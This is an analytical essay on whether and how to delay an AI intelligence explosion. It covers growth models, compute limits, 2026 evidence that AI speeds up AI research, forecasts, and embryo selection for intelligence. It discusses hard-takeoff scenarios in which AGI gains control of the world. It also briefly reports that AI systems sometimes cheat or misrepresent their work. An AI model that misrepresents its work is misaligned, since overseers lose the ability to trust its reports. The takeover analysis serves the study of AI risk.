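# Delaying an AI Singularity by Enhancing Human Abilities or Restricting AI Development

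## What an intelligence explosion is and how people have proposed to delay it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) that begins when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this continues far enough, it leads to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The singularity is the point after which an intelligence explosion makes events too fast or strange for people to predict or steer, though some writers use the word to mean the explosion itself.

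People who want to delay or avoid reaching that point have proposed two broad approaches, both decades old. One is human intelligence enhancement, meaning any method that makes living or future people better at solving intellectual problems. The other is restricting AI development, whether by law, by treaty or by the developers' own choice.

### From Good to Chalmers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

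The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote this passage often drop the condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good states that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. On Barrat's reading, Good thought that the arms race, pollution and war called for better thinking than people could supply. Good was therefore arguing for haste in the subject's founding paper. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant of many years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

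In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and asked whether it could be avoided. He thought it might never arrive if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the computers of the time might fall short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress would level off before any machine "woke up". He did not think people could prevent it deliberately. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first, and that work would go on even if every government were in deadly fear of the result. Vinge cites no history of attempted bans to support this argument, but anyone who proposes to restrict AI still has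 to answer it.

Vinge thought people could choose the route to the singularity. Alongside AI he described "Intelligence Amplification", an older name for human enhancement, which included better networks and interfaces, direct links between brains and computers, and perhaps biological improvement of the intellect. He expected this to be easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. He offered amplified people as another way of *reaching* the singularity. He had hoped it would be safer but ended up unsure, because enhancing individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and people have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

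The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the idea into a form that a critic can attack premise by premise. In his notation, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
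2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He supports the first premise by arguing that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should be able to as well, and that the brain is a machine that a computer could in principle imitate. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. An AI built by writing a program or using a learning algorithm would soon have a better successor, because programmers can improve almost any program or learning algorithm. The same doesn't hold for a computer copy of a human brain, because making the copy more faithful wouldn't make it smarter.

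Good's reasoning is in the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its human makers by some ratio δ. If its ability to design AI exceeds theirs in the same proportion, it can build a successor that exceeds it by δ, and so on. This argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, δ is 1.1 and a hundredfold gain takes log<sub>δ</sub> 100, or about 49, generations. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total never passes about 21%. The dispute about explosions is almost entirely about which of these two patterns is closer to the truth.

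Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability would be enough if better programmers can create still better programmers. Other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, would also explode only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability or with the capacity to create systems that have them.

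The phrase "absent defeaters" allows for delay. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People may not want to build the next system, or may use legal, financial or military means to stop others from building it, and the AI systems themselves may decline to create successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, though he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that their government would not try to prevent an explosion because, as Vinge had also argued, holding back would make it more likely that a foreign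 power got there first.

### What counts as a delay

"Delay" can mean at least three things. A *later start* postpones the beginning of the explosion. Under a ten-year ban on more capable systems, AI takes over the work of improving AI perhaps ten years later than it otherwise would, and the rise after that may be just as steep. A *slower climb* stretches out the rise, so that a jump that would have taken one year takes ten. Developers can do this deliberately through pacing, which means slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it. A *stop at a chosen level* lets AI improve up to a ceiling and holds it there. A halt, meaning a complete stop to the development of more capable general AI, sets the ceiling at the level AI has reached when the halt begins.

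The value of a ten-year delay depends on whether it comes from slowing the climb or postponing its start. A slower climb gives people a series of gradually better systems to test and correct, while a postponed start leaves them with only the weaker systems that already exist. Postponement could even make the climb steeper. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey that covers most of the early proposals, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy describe what happens if hardware improves faster than software. By the time someone writes the software for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains), there is enough cheap computing power to run thousands or millions of copies at once. Restricting software research but not chip-making would make this more likely.

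The survey borrows a division of scenarios that roughly matches these senses. Under "capped intelligence", something prevents every AGI from exceeding a level roughly comparable with humans. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has suggested that a limited AI might enforce this cap. In a "soft takeoff", AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them as this happens. In a "hard takeoff", an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a takeoff could be soft for ten years, making people complacent, and then turn hard after a breakthrough in hardware.

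Human enhancement is just as ambiguous. Its advocates may hope to keep people level with AI, so that superintelligent machines would have no great advantage over superintelligent humans. This looks like the weakest hope over the long run. Chalmers expects any brain with a biological core to hit limits of speed and architecture, which would make enhancement at best a first stage of an explosion. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, expects this to help people keep pace for only a couple of additional decades.

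Enhancement could instead help people make AI safe. They would need to solve the problem of alignment, which is making an AI's aims match what its makers or humanity intend, before machines surpass them, but they wouldn't have to keep up with machines forever. The survey cites the suggestion that cognitive enhancement might make baffling problems tractable, but also raises the worry that people who are better at solving problems are better at inventing dangerous technologies.

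Enhancement could also remove the reason to build superintelligence. Good argued for haste because he thought humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine to solve problems beyond its own intelligence. Smarter people would need such a machine less. But companies and states would still have the motive that Vinge stressed, which is to gain an advantage over their rivals.

Only this last use of enhancement would slow AI down. Enhancing people to keep level with AI raises the standard that AI must beat without slowing its progress, while faster safety research shortens the time people need to make AI safe. Both might do as much good as a delay, but a plan that relies on them should not count them as extra time before an intelligence explosion.

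Sotala and Yampolskiy sort responses to AGI into actions by society, external constraints on AGI systems, and constraints built into their design. Three of the actions by society are relevant to delay, and Sotala and Yampolskiy judge some of them much more favorably than others.

They are "generally supportive" of regulating research but admit that they do not know which form would work. The proposals they review include boards that could restrict or forbid dangerous projects, a treaty under which states would suspend research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern, and a policy of speeding up safety work relative to capability work. They give more space to the difficulties than to the proposals. A single state that refuses to cooperate could undo the whole scheme, no one has drawn a clear line between AGI and ordinary software, and limits might tempt a rival to go faster.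 They still favor regulation because they count an arms race among the worst possible scenarios and because states have brought many other technologies under international rules.

They are more favorable toward enhancing human capabilities than one might expect, but mainly through uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. An uploaded research team could run much faster than ordinary people and so gain extra working years for safety research before anyone else caught up. Uploading might also backfire if the brain research behind it led to AGI first. They treat it as a way to gain time, since they expect that AGIs would eventually outperform uploads at everything. They see little promise in drugs, genetic changes and implants, because a partly biological brain would still run at the speed of its biological part.

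They reject relinquishment, the permanent abandonment of technology that could lead to AGI, as not viable. They find no precedent for permanently giving up a general, multi-purpose technology. In the usual examples, the technology eventually returned. Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s but later fought in the Second World War, and China renounced seafaring in the 1400s but now has a navy. These cases are evidence against permanent relinquishment, but they also support the possibility of delay, because putting a technology aside for a few generations is a long delay.

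### Whether there will be an explosion to delay

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks the whole discussion rests on growth assumptions that nobody has properly supported. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than the average human's. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt that this evidence exists.

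Several obstacles could slow an intelligence explosion. First, good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, whoever is fishing, so replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. Second, bottlenecks limit how much automation can speed up research. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Third, hardware faces physical and financial limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Fourth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources that go into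 it. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers sharply, and he is clearly right on one point. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by remarking that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, so it cannot show that returns stay high through dozens of generations.

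The best answer to Thorstad gives up the general form of the thesis. Chalmers had already noted that proportionality need hold only over the limited range that leads to superintelligence, and that even with diminishing returns, a modest rise in intelligence and a large rise in speed would together produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. Thorstad himself acknowledges that several models of explosive growth include diminishing returns. In these models, the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, which is a question of growth equations and measurement. This fits his own example of computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet transistor counts kept doubling because companies added labour and capital. AI that can do research would also add labour, because its owners can copy it.

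Two of his other reasons are weaker than they look. The first is that bottlenecks limit progress, but that limit rises sharply as automation nears completion. Automating 90% of the work makes progress at most ten times faster, while automating 99% raises the limit to a hundred times. Sotala and Yampolskiy use similar reasoning to warn that early automation may look harmless but the last few steps may not. The second is that gains are linear, which depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers made the general point that changing the scale used to measure intelligence can make the argument for an intelligence explosion succeed or fail.

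Thorstad makes a strong case against expecting intelligence to multiply a thousandfold in months, but a much weaker one against expecting a few years of rapid growth that levels off at several times the ability of the best human researchers. Growth of that size would still be worth delaying.

If Thorstad is nevertheless right, AI would improve slowly even without restrictions. By his figures, AI whose intelligence doubled every two years would need twenty years to become a thousand times more intelligent, and at 2% growth a year it would need almost 350. Restricting development would then achieve less, because progress would already be slow, but it would have the same drawbacks. Human enhancement would be more valuable, because slow methods would have time to work. Thorstad adds that later generations, who would be richer and better informed, might be better able to act than people are now.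 Sotala and Yampolskiy observe, however, that AGIs need not be much more intelligent than people to be dangerous if they can copy themselves and coordinate well, and gradual automation could give them power without an intelligence explosion.

As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. It does not yet do most of the work, which also includes choosing experiments, running them on limited computing power and judging the results.

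## What sets the speed of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion speeds up if research effort grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, and fades if it doesn't. Most of the recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run technological growth. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how the equation applies to AI.

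### The growth equation

Leaving out a constant, the equation is

dA/dt = R<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a system can do with a given amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, the effect behind Thorstad's figures on drug research.

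Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>. With human researchers, R stays nearly fixed over a few years because companies can only hire so many people. Each improvement in software then increases A<sup>β</sup> while R<sup>λ</sup> barely changes, so growth slows.

When AIs do the research, the number of researchers, R, depends on a company's compute, C, and on how much work its software gets out of each unit of compute, A. Substituting R = C · A turns the growth rate from R<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup> into C<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Each improvement speeds up the next one if λ is larger than β, but progress slows if λ is smaller, even with AI doing all the research. The condition for acceleration is usually stated as r > 1, where r is the ratio λ/β.

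Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. Each doubling of A then takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes a little over five, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

Ord takes the model's prediction of infinite growth as a sign that the model must stop matching reality some time before the predicted date, perhaps because software reaches a limit. He also points out that A measures efficiency, so strictly speaking the model describes an explosion in research labour. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making systems more intelligent.

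Ord's main correction is to account for the time each cycle of the loop takes. An improved system helps with research only once it has been trained and deployed. If that interval is fixed, A can grow very fast but cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Training runs can currently take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.5, the doubling time would fall from six months to three after five doublings. With one doubling per generation, it could then fall no further without faster training. Ord thinks a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers can no longer shorten the interval. A rule setting a minimum time between generations would therefore directly limit the speed of the loop.

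### Estimates of the ratio

When growth is steady, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from historical records. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) uses such evidence to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

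In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Eth and Davidson, so this is not an independent check. They cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

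These numbers are less reliable than they look. The estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* put a lot of probability above 1, but the plausible range also includes values below 1. The available measures of research effort and its results are also poor.

AI could still greatly speed up software progress if the ratio r is below 1, because r determines only how the pace of progress changes after AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat the initial speed-up as a separate quantity. If that speed-up is tenfold, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, progress slows from then on but returns to its original pace only after software has become 100,000 times more efficient.

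The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, focuses instead on research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from them. In the model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. By the last stage, better coding hardly helps because compute for experiments is scarce. The fastest explosions usually require taste to improve faster than good ideas become harder to find. This is the same comparison as between λ and β, except that the gain comes from better experiments instead of more researchers. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% in under three years.

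### What happens if compute is halved

After AI has taken over research, halving C multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>−λ</sup>. If λ is 1, progress runs at half its former speed, and a rise that would have taken twelve months takes twenty-four. If λ is 0.5, progress runs at 71% of its former speed, and the same rise takes seventeen months. The climb is slower in the sense used earlier, but r is unchanged, so a loop that was speeding up continues to do so.

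AI researchers need compute to run, and both human and AI researchers need it to test their ideas. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × (R&D compute)<sup>0.45</sup>. By this formula, halving the compute for experiments slows progress by human researchers to 73% of its former speed. If the researchers are AIs, halving the compute also halves the labour, because the chips run the researchers too, and progress slows to half its former speed.

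Speed of software progress after a halving of compute, compared with before:

| What research depends on | Humans do the research | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only, λ = 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Labour only, λ = 0.5 | 100% | 71% |
| Labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup> | 73% | 50% |

The need for experiments also makes an explosion harder to start, because better software multiplies the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion under this constraint. In a formula like Greenblatt's, only labour's share of the research feeds back, so the ratio is multiplied by that share. With a share of 0.55, a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.66 and a ratio of 1.9 to 1.05. If Ho and Whitfill's estimates treat labour and compute as one combined input, most of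 their range would fall below the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu's result depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a company with many AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by having them think harder about which experiments to run. If σ is below 1, compute caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion from software alone would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could cause one without AI, which does not fit the evidence of diminishing returns.

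The available data are not enough to determine the value of σ. Chan and colleagues report that the little evidence available rules out a software-only explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may not reliably show what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones and might get better at it. Lifland adds that a company with a vast AI workforce could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

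This uncertainty is a bigger problem for forecasters than for people who want to limit compute. If experiments are a hard bottleneck, the explosion to be delayed is smaller, and whoever controls the chips can control it. If they are not, limiting compute still shrinks the AI workforce. A limit would achieve least if labour could easily replace experiments and λ were low. With λ at 0.3, for example, halving compute would leave progress at 81% of its former speed, and halving the speed would take a tenfold cut in compute.

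### Why human researchers come to matter less

Human enhancement acts on the human part of R. If a method made each of a company's 3,000 researchers 50% more productive before any automation, research labour would rise by half and, with Greenblatt's exponent, progress would speed up by 25%. But Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. If the company had even one million of these AI equivalents, the same enhancement would raise total labour by 0.15%.

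The real decline would probably be less smooth, because this sum treats people and AI as interchangeable. Tasks that still need a person would be bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes. If AI did nine-tenths of a laboratory's work almost instantly, the human staff would set the pace, and doubling their speed would nearly double the laboratory's. The effect of human ability might therefore peak shortly before it falls to almost nothing.

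In either case, human enhancement can affect the pace of AI research mainly before AI can do all of that research itself, and it might make that happen sooner by making researchers more productive. Limits on compute affect experiments both before and after that point, and afterward they also affect the AI workforce.

### Evidence from 2026

AI is doing a rapidly growing share of research and development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that the proportion AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by then more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. People still supervised the agents, and Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26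 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company as saying that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best public evidence of how much faster AI is improving. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

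The published part of the case relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analytical choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

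Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

METR may credit too much of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause, but it did not rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionately more compute. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, limits on R&D compute would be more effective than METR's figure implies.

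Staff impressions are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be unaided, double what they had said a few months earlier about a previous model. With Greenblatt's exponents and fixed compute, twelve times the labour would make progress almost four times as fast, twice what METR estimated. Doubling the speed of progress would take only about 3.5 times the labour. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that a large rise in code output also implies a smaller rise in research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

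METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Chan and colleagues write that Google reports using AI in almost all of its coding, technical design and research brainstorming, though more for some tasks than for others. That shows how widely Google's staff use AI, but not whether they make faster progress. Chan and colleagues also list weaknesses that still require human help. AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

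The loop has probably begun at Anthropic, in the limited sense that AI now noticeably speeds up the work of building better AI. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to trigger an explosion but are likely approaching that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

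METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within twelve months. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

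### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones on the way to full automation. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, an AI so capable that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

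The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, and Lifland's own median was mid-2032. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In one of their methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, a gain equal to the unassisted speed. He expected this gain to double every five months and set the threshold for an Automated Coder at a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19 times the unassisted speed. A 19-fold increase takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

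METR's report upset these forecasts in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read it as implying that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All of them now expect one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

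Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the trend. Among runs of the full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November, the median date was February 2027. The median was later among runs that also matched a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them depend on the same METR estimate. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of a doubling, the figure of 1.7 should be 1.5 at most. The analysis was also published in a hurry and warns of possible modelling errors, though it considers them very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would still be surprised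 to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

If any of these dates is right, an enhancement method that takes more than about two years to work would come too late to affect the start of an explosion, unless something else slowed AI first.

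## Ways of raising human intelligence and how long each would take

Getting enhanced researchers would take the years needed to develop a method, plus the years before the people it enhances can do research. If the method acts on embryos, that second period includes a whole childhood. Methods that act on adults would avoid this delay, but nobody has shown that any of them produces a large gain.

Most estimates are in IQ points. The IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) surveys methods from gene editing to sleep, though Benson-Tilsen labels the numbers in its summary table as made up. He is a former alignment researcher who now promotes genetic enhancement. He wants to create many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard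 deviations above the mean, because he doubts that anyone alive today can solve the philosophical problems behind alignment in the decades available. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion would score that high.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA at places where people commonly differ, and add up the many small effects that earlier studies linked to a trait. The total is called a polygenic score. Parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted, with its DNA unchanged.

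The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = E[max of n] × s

E[max of n] is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the mean, on average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The other factor, s, is the spread of the genetic score among siblings, in IQ points.

Suppose a score explains 16% of the variance in IQ. Its correlation with IQ is then √0.16 = 0.4, so its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4 × 15 = 6 points across the population. As *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, siblings have half the genetic variance of the population, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √2 to 4.24 points. The gain is then about 5 points with five embryos (1.16 × 4.24) and about 6.5 points with ten (1.54 × 4.24).

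Better scores and more embryos both bring diminishing returns. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance the score explains, so a score must explain four times as much variance to double the gain. The best of a thousand embryos would be only about twice as far above average as the best of ten.

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known table of such gains in 2014. They expected 4.2 points from choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten, 18.8 from the best of a hundred and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. Their figures differ from those above only because they set s at 7.5 points. By the same formula, that requires a score that explains half the variance in IQ, so their table shows what selection might do with a far better score than anyone has.

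Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, gives a lower limit. If common genetic variants explain 33% of the variance in test scores, using the best possible polygenic score to choose among ten embryos would raise IQ by 9 points. The best polygenic score available in 2016 would have raised it by about 3.

Companies now advertise larger gains from embryo selection. Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up, released a new intelligence score in September 2026 and promoted it with a figure of 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The expected gain over picking at random is half that, about 7 points, or about 5 with five embryos. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* had estimated gains of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with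 five.

Expected gain in IQ points from implanting the top-scoring embryo, before IVF losses:

| Estimate | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell study, 2019 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Score explaining 16% of variance | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 5 | 7 |
| Gwern's upper limit (33% of variance) | 7 | 9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

(The five-embryo figures in the last two rows come from putting their assumptions into the formula.)

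#### How far to trust the scores

Nucleus's figure of a 14.3-point IQ gap among ten embryos implies a genetic score that explains about 19% of the variance, which matches the share the company reports from its tests on siblings. The IQ measure is a 13-question reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and two sittings by the same person correlate at only about 0.6. Nucleus corrected for this unreliability to reach 19%. Without the correction, the score explains about 12%.

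The correction is legitimate in principle, because a child's genes affect their ability and not their luck on a short test. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* estimates that any score of this kind could explain at most 14% of the variance among siblings, which gives about 6 points with ten embryos. Nucleus's corrected figure of 19% is above that limit, but the 14% refers to results on a noisy test. If that test were equally unreliable, the limit would be about 23% of the variance in underlying ability, so the correction removes much of the apparent contradiction.

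A harder problem is that polygenic scores predict differences between families better than differences within them. Parents who pass on certain genes also tend to pass on money, schooling and neighbourhoods, and a score trained on unrelated people partly reflects both. Embryos from the same couple will share the same home, so only the direct effect of the genes matters when choosing between them. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, found that these family effects are strongest for cognitive and educational traits. Emily Merchant, writing for UC Davis, reports that scores for years of education explain about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

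If a 16% intelligence score lost as much as that, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 6.5 points to 3.8. The loss may well be smaller. In UK Biobank sibling pairs, the effect of one recent score built without education data was only about 12% smaller than among unrelated people, and a loss of that size would leave a gain of 5.7 points. Outsiders cannot check this by rebuilding the commercial scores, because companies keep their methods secret. The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the training data comes from Europeans.

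In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a watchdog run by the advertising industry, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo will be the smartest. Freedom Bunker reports that the company said it would appeal. Both sides could be right about the numbers. A score that explains 19% of the variance between siblings would pick the brighter of two about 64% of the time. That is a poor prediction for one child, but it still produces an average gain over thousands of children, and the supply of researchers depends on the average.

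Medical bodies firmly oppose polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) concludes that clinics should not offer the screening outside research, and rules out selection for nonmedical traits without discussing it. The society's European counterpart, ESHRE, calls individual predictions highly unreliable. Both judgments concern disease risk, so neither is really evidence about intelligence scores. Clinics offer the tests anyway. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a patient in California who paid about $10,000 to have Nucleus screen her embryos, mainly because she hoped for a healthy child.

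#### What survives the clinic

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but often it doesn't. The best embryo may not survive freezing, the second-best may fail to implant, and many patients start with only a few. When Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, selecting with the 2016 score raised IQ by only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Scaling those results up to a 16% score gives roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points. Younger couples without fertility problems would do better because they would have more embryos.

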